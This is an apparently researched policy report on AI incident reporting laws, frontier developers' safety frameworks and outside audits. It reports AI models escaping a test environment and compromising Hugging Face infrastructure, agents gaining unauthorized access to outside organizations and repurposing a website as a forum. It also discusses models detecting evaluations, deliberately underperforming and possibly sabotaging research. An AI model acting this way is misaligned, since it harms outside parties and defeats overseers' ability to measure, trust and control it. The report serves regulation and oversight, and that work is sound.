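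The reports also don't include the number of scans a device has read, and there is no equivalent of police crash records to show how often doctors would have missed the same tumours without the device. A hospital system could count the scans and have specialists recheck a random sample. That would give a better estimate of the error rate than waiting for complaints, but it would require a new study separate from incident reporting.

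### The rules for frontier developers

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | California | New York | European Union |
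|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for developers | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| What they must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| Required usage figures | None | None | None |

The text of SB 53, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, adds a faster duty for emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. For other incidents, it reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office's form must ask for four things:

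- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model

The law doesn't require the form to cover the cause, the model's version, the developer's response or the amount of use, though the office could ask for more. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. NHTSA, by contrast, requires an update when a company receives important new information about a serious crash.

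One of the EU's two incident-reporting duties, Article 73 of the AI Act, will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a template for these reports. The main high-risk rules have been postponed, so this duty has produced little to study.

Article 55 already applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the harms that can make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission published a reporting template for these models in November 2025,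 according to the consultancy RSM.

A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail to the EU AI Act's incident reporting rules. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that the Code's reporting commitments apply throughout a model's life, including before release. The Code also sets deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the Code treats near misses as a reason to reassess risks, although the Act never mentions them. The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to report borderline cases.

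The duty has applied since August 2025, but Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* notes that the Commission could investigate and impose fines only from August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The enforcement unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web.

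### Why California's duty didn't cover the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models left a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, and an outside team later investigated it.

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law defines a critical safety incident in four ways, and the table compares the public facts with each definition.

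| What the law counts | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (its learned numerical settings) without permission, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Far below the law's scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | The models escaped, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
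| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The last category comes closest to covering the escape. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) attribute the gap to the law's focus on death, injury and catastrophic risk from behaviour outside an evaluation. The models were in an evaluation when they escaped. Arguably, the exception for evaluations shouldn't apply, because OpenAI designed this one to test hacking skills, not to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI. Even then, the law would require deception and evidence of increased catastrophic risk, and a model can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone.

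New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours, instead of 15 days, would not have helped under the same definition, because a developer that concludes it has nothing to report will not file a report under either deadline.

Excluding near misses seriously weakens the evidence for setting thresholds, because nuclear regulators get most of their evidence about rare accidents from such events. Under most of California's definition, a frontier developer has to report an incident only after someone is hurt. If a model escapes 50 times without injuring anyone, the state may receive no reports and may not learn of the problem until a disaster occurs.

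### Why the EU's duty probably did

OpenAI reported the hack to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The wording of the rules gives their conclusion some support. The Act's definition includes serious harm to property, even if nobody is injured, and sets no minimum as high as California's $1 billion. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that companies should report, and covers the period before a model's release. However, the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act's legal definition. Someone who thought the damage to Hugging Face was not serious could argue that OpenAI had reported more than it had to.

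A bigger doubt is whether the Act covers testing, since it generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers think this exemption covers such tests. However, the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and a test that ends up inside another company's systems looks rather like one. But OpenAI hadn't intended to test its models there, and no court has decided the question.

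Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. Anthropic's case involved unauthorized access to three organizations. According to Constantin, both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Such requests can fill gaps in a first report if the authority has enough staff to follow up.

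Whether other incidents are reported can depend on how each company interprets the rules. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had not filed a report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, an online software registry. The independent security researchers who revealed the activity said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv suggested the company might be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

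Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Hennis wrote on September 8 that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about it. Ten days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face hack but not the forum incident. One of them may have confused the two cases. The EU has no public list of reports, so outsiders can't reliably count even one company's reports about its best-known incidents.

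### What OpenAI and Wiener wanted instead

In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen the law by covering frontier models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

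That definition would fit the Hugging Face hack well. It would be less likely to cover a model that escaped its test environment but didn't threaten anyone's confidential data, or one that took over an abandoned website. A regulator trying to estimate how often models escape would want to hear about those cases too.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". An executive interviewed for the article thought smaller competitors might struggle to afford similar measures, so the proposal could also protect OpenAI's lead. That is a reason to examine the cost of the rules, though the gap in the law exists either way.

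Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed the narrowing of the state's approach. Pho reports that Wiener thought Governor Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to report within 72 hours certain incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred. These included cases in which a model acted on its own. Whether the Hugging Face hack met that standard would still have been a matter of judgement, but OpenAI would have found it harder to conclude that it owed no report.

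A broader definition would still not produce a rate. To calculate one, the state would need to know how many hours the models worked on their own, or how many tests gave them a chance to escape. Developers could probably supply these figures more easily than carmakers can supply the mileage of privately owned cars, because the tests run on computers the developers control or rent.

### California's first annual summary

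California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the Legislature and the governor its first annual report on critical safety incidents by January 1, 2027, and another every January after that.

According to the law's text on Counsel Stack, the report will contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office has reviewed. The office must leave out sensitive information, on much the same grounds that companies can use to redact their published reports. The original incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and researchers can't use that law to obtain them. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office only has to review reports from developers.

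Aggregation protects anonymity well when there are thousands of cases, so a health department can publish flu deaths by age and county without identifying anyone. But only a few companies train frontier models, and the definition of an incident is so narrow that the total for 2026 may be zero or close to it. If the office wrote that one incident had occurred in March during internal use, people in the industry might guess which company was involved. To prevent this, the office may have to omit the month and circumstances and publish little more than a number.

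A total of zero reported incidents would be especially hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing dangerous happened, that developers failed to notice or report incidents, or that the incidents fell outside the law's definition. The last is a real possibility, since none of the breakouts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer triggered the law, according to Constantin. Unless developers report such events voluntarily, the official record of 2026 may omit the year's most widely discussed AI safety incidents.

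Later totals may not be comparable with the first. The law lets the office accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule, even if that rule doesn't require developers to send reports to California. If a large developer switched to federal reporting, the state's total could fall without any change in the number of incidents.

The summary could still be useful if the office gives a separate total for each part of the definition and says how many reports it received and how many it judged not to qualify. Legislators could then see which parts never apply and consider changing them. The office may also send legislators individual reports, after considering the risks of disclosure, so they could learn much more about the causes than the public can. But neither the totals nor the required contents of the reports include how much frontier models are used, so nobody could calculate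 from them how often the models cause harm.

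## What frontier developers' safety frameworks and model reports show

Frontier developers also have to write about risks that have not yet led to an incident, in their safety frameworks and model reports. Model reports, often called "system cards", describe how one model performed. Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, so a regulator who wanted one limit for every developer would probably start with those thresholds.

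### What developers have to write down

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework on ten subjects (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These include how the developer uses thresholds to identify dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, and protects unreleased models from theft. The state does not set the thresholds or the tests, and the law refers only to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer".

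When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. CSIS reports that legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 and dropped it before the final vote. A company that used no outside evaluator therefore only has to disclose that it used none.

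The EU's voluntary Code of Practice covers thresholds in more detail. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the Code must define "measurable" tiers of capability for the main risks, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, add a safety margin, and estimate when it will have a model that passes the next tier. But the company chooses the tiers, and it may express its risk estimates in words such as "moderate".

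The Code's model reports are much more detailed than California's summaries. They must include all the test results that matter for understanding a model's risks, explain how the company ran and scored the tests, and give at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each test. The company must also describe the conditions under which its argument for releasing the model would no longer hold. Most of this detail goes only to the EU's AI Office.

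| Document | What the public can see | What an authority receives |
|---|---|---|
| California: framework | The text, with any redactions | No separate copy |
| California: report on a new model | Summaries, with any redactions | No separate copy |
| California: risks from a company's own use of its models | Nothing | A summary, normally every three months |
| EU Code: framework | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risks | The full text within five business days |
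| EU Code: model report | A summary, under the same condition | The full report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report |

In California, a company that redacts a document must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The state's public records law exempts the summaries about internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither California nor the EU specifies what companies should disclose about internal use. One developer could report how long its models work without supervision while another left this out.

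The AI Office is therefore likely to have the best collection of evidence. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that about five to 15 companies would have these duties, few enough for officials to read every report.

### One threshold in three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for models that could help people without specialist training make biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists OpenAI's April 2025 framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025. The table compares these two frameworks with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026. Google DeepMind has since published version 3.1, so some of its framework's wording may have changed.

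| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | People with a basic relevant technical background | People or groups with low to medium resources |
| How much help is too much | Significant help to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat | Enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
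| Baseline | None stated for this threshold | Tools available in 2021 | No date stated |
| Test | No fixed test or score | Automated tests and, where needed, closer studies, with no fixed score | Early-warning tests, with no score in the framework |
| Safeguards | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, searches for weaknesses, and security against theft | Protections against misuse and a high standard of security | Protections against misuse and a recommended level of security |
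| Rule for deciding | The company expects to be able to argue that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but doesn't guarantee it | Company leaders decide whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | A governance body in the company decides whether the argument for safety is adequate |

Small differences between these similar wordings could matter. Anthropic and OpenAI define the user by skill, and Google DeepMind by resources. A rich group with no biologist fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions better, while an expert with little money fits Google DeepMind's better. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm and OpenAI's on what a model can do, as with their cyber thresholds. Of the two, only Google DeepMind therefore has to estimate how many people would try to cause harm and how often they would succeed.

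Anthropic has a more precise threshold for novel weapons. It applies when a well-resourced team could use a model for work that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist of a kind that is rare (numbering in the "hundreds", for example). The harm has to be at least comparable to COVID-19, and the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These details make the threshold easier to discuss, but there is still no score that would show when a model had reached it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine this.

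The safeguards in the table also differ in how firmly Anthropic has committed to them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* distinguishes what Anthropic commits to regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of those recommendations were commitments in the previous version of the policy.

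### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to some baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk under the baseline

In a hypothetical study, researchers ask amateurs to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a step in making a weapon. With the new model, 30% succeed.

| Baseline | Success under the baseline | Increase with the new model |
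|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 10% | 20 points |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 15% | 15 points |
| Competitors' current models | 28% | 2 points |

If a company tolerated an increase of up to ten points, the same model would exceed the limit under the first two baselines and be well within it under the third, even though all three calculations are correct.

The differences alone can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose one company reports an increase of eight percentage points over 2021 tools and another reports three points over competitors' models. Given the baselines in the table, 18% of amateurs succeed with the first model and 31% with the second, even though the smaller increase makes the second model look safer.

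There is a reasonable case for comparing a model with its competitors, since withholding a model that adds two points to the success rate does little good if everyone can use one that is nearly as helpful. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledges the adjustment. But when models are compared with their competitors, the baseline rises with each release. If three companies in turn each released a model four points above the best existing one, the success rate would rise by 12 points without any of them exceeding a five-point limit.

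SB 53 has its own baseline, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can discount instructions that anyone could find in a textbook, but not instructions available only from a competitor's chatbot. The exclusion does not cover what a model does on its own, such as carrying out a cyberattack.

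The EU Code also uses comparisons, exempting a company from publishing a summary of a model report if the model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through a full risk assessment. This requirement should limit the kind of gradual decline in safety that can occur when regulators clear each new medical device by comparing it with the last.

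Companies could make their results comparable without agreeing on a single baseline. If each published the success rate with its model and the rates under several baselines, readers could calculate the differences. The companies would still have to use the same test, because a 30% success rate on an easy procedure may be less worrying than a 10% rate on a hard one.

### How twelve frameworks scored

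In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, the passage that supported it and a suggestion for improvement.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated what a hypothetical company would score if it adopted the best practice of any company on each criterion.

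| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

The combined score is lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, which matters most for setting a threshold. Companies could improve their governance a lot by copying one another, but copying would improve risk analysis and evaluation less because no company does this well. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

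Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. This wording makes it hard for a regulator to show that a company broke a commitment. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company with careful private procedures and a short public document would score badly. The criteria also come from a framework by Campos and others, and Campos co-wrote the study, so someone who disagreed with that framework might give different scores. But the low marks for risk tolerance don't depend much on the choice of criteria, since a reader can see that a framework gives no number.

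Several companies have revised their frameworks since December 2025, and Anthropic has completely rewritten its own, so some of the scores apply to versions no longer in force.

### Changes the companies didn't announce

To learn from these revisions, a regulator would need to know what had changed. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version of 12 developers' frameworks, along with each company's own account of its revisions. Zhu then compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, one commitment at a time. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, a threshold, how strongly the company was bound, or what would happen after a bad result.

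Companies had published an account of the revision for eight of the 12 pairs, which contained 392 material changes.

| What a reader could learn from the company's account | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this commitment had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only that this commitment or type of commitment had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Of the 392 changes, 252 (64%) were unreported under a strict standard, which requires the account to identify the change and its direction. The figure was 30% under a lenient standard that accepts a general reference to that type of commitment.

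Some of the changes affected thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that substantially sped up AI research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version compared progress with "historical rates" and gave no number. The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Zhu found that thresholds and triggers repeatedly lost numbers in this way, which is the opposite of what supporters of disclosure-first laws hope for.

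Across all 12 pairs, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and counting these lowers the share to just under half. Changes that weakened commitments were more often silent than changes that strengthened them, at 70% against 52% under the strict standard.

One serious limitation of the study, which Zhu acknowledges, is that no other human coded the changes independently. A version of Claude did the first round of coding, and other Claude models checked it. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. In a sample, the checkers agreed with the final codes 94% of the time on whether the account had pointed to a change at all, but only 76% of the time when they also had to separate full announcements from partial ones, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure.

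Anthropic has published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for five revisions of its safety framework, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision, which made 86 material changes. Even with a redline, readers still have to work out which edits matter. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction.

### Did the 2026 duties improve disclosure?

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish any materially modified framework, with a justification for the change, within 30 days. The EU Code requires a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed. Both requirements are weaker than the list Zhu proposes, because a company can explain the general purpose of a revision without identifying each commitment it loosened.

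The early evidence shows no improvement. In the three revisions published before 2026, 60% of material changes were silent under the strict standard, compared with 67% in the five published afterwards. This doesn't mean the law made disclosure worse, because the two groups involve different companies and very different revisions. One of the later revisions came from Naver, a South Korean company that the law may not cover. The comparison also leaves out several 2026 Anthropic revisions that came with redlines, which would lower the later figure.

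xAI gave no public account of its June 2026 revision, which Zhu found had made 44 material changes. At first sight, that looks like a missing justification. But the law applies the word "material" to the framework as a whole and doesn't define it, and a company can keep its legally required framework in a separate document. An outsider would have to settle both points before calling the silence a violation.

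Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary, and the company addresses SB 53's definitions in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu found that the framework's changelog covered four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic had removed the three earlier texts from its site, so readers couldn't check the changes it described. New York's employers create a similar problem when they replace old hiring audits with new ones.

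None of this shows whether developers sent California their summaries on internal use or gave the AI Office complete model reports. The AI Office could answer part of the question by comparing the versions of each signatory's framework, all of which it should have.

### Models that recognise a test

Even complete reports would be misleading if models behaved differently during tests. Suppose a model acts improperly in 5% of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. The rate that testers measure is then

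measured rate = real rate × share of tests the model doesn't recognise

If the model recognises 60% of the tests, the measured rate is 5% × 0.4 = 2%. If its successor recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. The new model looks four times safer, although it behaves the same in real use.

Anthropic expects to remain able to argue that its models won't carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. But it doesn't guarantee this, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The EU Code also lists a model's ability to tell whether it is being evaluated as a possible source of risk.

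A related problem is that a model could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The European Commission includes this in the Code's definition of deception. A model that completes a simulated attack clearly has the ability to do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested, but one that fails may have been unable to finish or may have held back. Test results are therefore better evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold than that it hasn't.

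Evaluators can also cause a misleadingly low score. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Outsiders could judge that risk more easily if every report stated how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use.

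### Tests that have become too easy

A benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all get nearly everything right. One model might solve 97 of 100 programming tasks that each take an expert a few hours, while another solves 99. The second might be only slightly better, or it might also be able to finish projects that take a month, which the test doesn't include. The last few failures may even come from faulty questions.

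This makes it harder to apply a threshold for something like automated AI research. A score of 20% on a test of short tasks would be good evidence that a model couldn't replace a research team, but a score of 99% wouldn't show whether it could. Charnock and colleagues warn that two of the benchmarks they recommend for tracking this ability, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, may be close to the point where they no longer rule much out for the most capable models.

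In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage Anthropic's work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than its predecessor.

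Anthropic's current threshold for AI research relies less on benchmarks. It applies if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research automation plausibly doubles the rate of progress. In the company's example, a measure of scale and efficiency normally grows ninefold each year, so doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one and multiply the measure by 81 (9 × 9). This definition is unusually precise for a safety framework. But a company may be able to confirm a doubling only after it has happened, and must then decide how much of it was due to AI and how much to extra staff or computing power.

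Developers can also replace an old benchmark with a harder one, but the new scores then can't be compared directly with the old ones. A model that scores 40% on the new test isn't necessarily weaker than one that scored 90% on the old test. Running a few older models on both tests would show how the two sets of scores relate. Officials in Canada could do the same by scoring old systems with a new questionnaire.

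### Why developers want flexibility and redactions

Developers argue that fixed rules would often be wrong. In a small example from Anthropic's 2024 review, the company's policy required new evaluations every three months, but one set finished three days late because staff were improving the tests. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It explained the change, though a critic could call it a weaker commitment.

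The Anthropic policy's larger argument is that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. For this reason, the company no longer promises to follow its recommendations for the industry if other developers do not. The argument has some force, although any company could use it to justify lowering its standards. It also supports common legal limits, because a developer has less reason to fear falling behind if its competitors must follow the same rule. Anthropic thinks the best solution would be for third parties to judge every frontier developer's safety arguments.

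Charnock and colleagues give specific reasons for redaction. Details of how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, and a description of its safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, get around them. The researchers suggest publishing summaries, giving regulators the sensitive details in private, and releasing some information after a delay. They also mention a less persuasive reason for secrecy: disclosing how little humans supervise a model could damage a company's reputation.

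Developers have good security reasons to withhold the questions in a biological weapons test or the exact workings of a filter, but much weaker ones to withhold the number of trials, the margin of error or the baseline. A regulator would need all three to compare two models.

### What a regulator could use

The documents provide some of what a regulator would need to derive a limit in the way the hospital example did.

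| Input | What frameworks and model reports provide |
|---|---|
| A definition of the harm | Descriptions in words, on different scales |
| The level of risk to tolerate | Hardly any numbers |
| An account of how the harm would happen | Scenarios, which the EU Code requires but which may stay confidential |
| Something to measure | Many test results, from different tests and baselines |
| The relationship between the measure and the harm | Very little, except where a company models the risk |
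| A safety margin | Required by the EU Code, with the size left to the company |

Developers' safety frameworks and model reports are most useful for choosing what to measure. A regulator can see which abilities worry several developers, which tests they use, and which of those tests have become too easy. The documents are weakest on how test scores relate to harm, because companies still typically estimate capabilities rather than actual risk, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* observes. The EU's Code asks for risk estimates too, but lets each company choose the format.

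The AI Office can improve on this without a new law, at least for the companies that signed the Code. The Code entitles it to ask for a large number of random test inputs and outputs, and for detailed descriptions of the evaluations. Its staff could then score every developer's results in the same way and tell which differences come from the models and which from the tests. The companies would still have designed and run the tests, so an outsider would also have to check the work, as the evaluation group METR has done for an Anthropic report on sabotage risk.

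## What outside audits of frontier developers can establish

An Illinois law, SB 315, will soon require frontier developers to have outsiders audit their safety work every year. Latham & Watkins describes it as the first US law to require this. These audits will mainly establish whether a company followed its own rules, but a regulator setting a common threshold would need to know how dangerous the company's models are. Nobody has done an audit under the law yet, but Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside researchers carry out several reviews, on very different terms.

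### What Illinois will require

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start a year later. The table summarizes the Act's audit duty.

| Question | Answer in the law |
|---|---|
| Who needs an audit? | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
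| When? | Every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies |
| Who can do it? | A third party with auditing skills and experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety |
| What does the auditor check? | Whether the developer published and followed a safety framework, reported on new models, told the state about risks from internal use, and avoided materially false statements |
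| What does the public see? | A summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, within 30 days |
| What is the fine for skipping it? | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.

The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. The law does not mention access to the models, so the developer and the auditor could disagree about whether the auditor may run new tests.

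The audit covers only one section of the Act. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in another, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have.

State officials may learn little more than the public, because the developer must send them the redacted report and the law lets it redact the original too if they ask to see it. The developer must keep the full text for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterward.

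From 2027, Illinois will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, and it will publish a list of those that have. This improves on New York City's hiring law because outsiders will know whose audits to expect, although a company that wrongly believes it is too small to be covered would be missing from the list.

### Following a framework and being safe

Suppose two developers test their models on the same simulated cyberattack, and each model succeeds in 30% of its attempts (the figures are invented). Developer A's framework requires extra safeguards once a model succeeds 50% of the time, while developer B's requires them at 10%, so B adds safeguards and A doesn't.

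An auditor would find that both developers followed their frameworks. If B had left out one of its promised safeguards, it would have failed the audit while A passed, even though A's equally capable model had no extra safeguards. A regulator who compared only the verdicts would reward the developer with the weaker framework. Auditors of online platforms in the EU face the same problem when they accept a company's own definition of "timely".

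A safety audit would run the same test on both models, examine the safeguards, and estimate how much harm the models could do. Its results could inform a common threshold because they would be on the same scale.

Compliance audits could help indirectly by making a developer's figures more trustworthy. An auditor could confirm that a model succeeded in 30% of its attempts, that there were 200 attempts rather than ten, and that the developer didn't leave out a worse result. These checks wouldn't make the figures easier to compare with those from a different test.

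An audit under the Illinois law might address safety itself. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might have to examine a claim that a model's risk is low. However, the law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The auditor could accept such a claim without establishing that it was true.

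### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The evaluation group METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on risks from its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long argument about misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argues, for instance, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general. It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

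Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

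A simplified formula shows why the reason matters:

chance of a catastrophe = chance that a model tries to cause one × chance that it succeeds

Suppose alignment tests show only that the chance of a model attempting a catastrophe is below 10%, while its limited abilities keep the chance of an attempt succeeding below one in 1,000 (both figures are invented). The chance of a catastrophe is then below one in 10,000. If a later model could succeed one time in ten, the same alignment evidence would show only that the chance of a catastrophe was below one in 100. A regulator who accepted METR's reasoning would want a capability threshold at the point where limited ability stops being enough, but agreeing that current models are below that point doesn't establish where it is.

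METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the evidence in it supported the conclusion, but could not independently check whether that evidence was accurate or complete. Seeing the internal version was still useful, because examples missing from the public one led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

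Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that its feedback led only to minor changes.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was based on much more access, including a private version of the risk report and extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on July 15, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

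A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found especially informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

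The extra access let METR question whether models had crossed a threshold, but readers can't check most of the reasoning. If experts with private data can say only that a model has plausibly crossed a threshold, a court would struggle to enforce that threshold as a legal limit.

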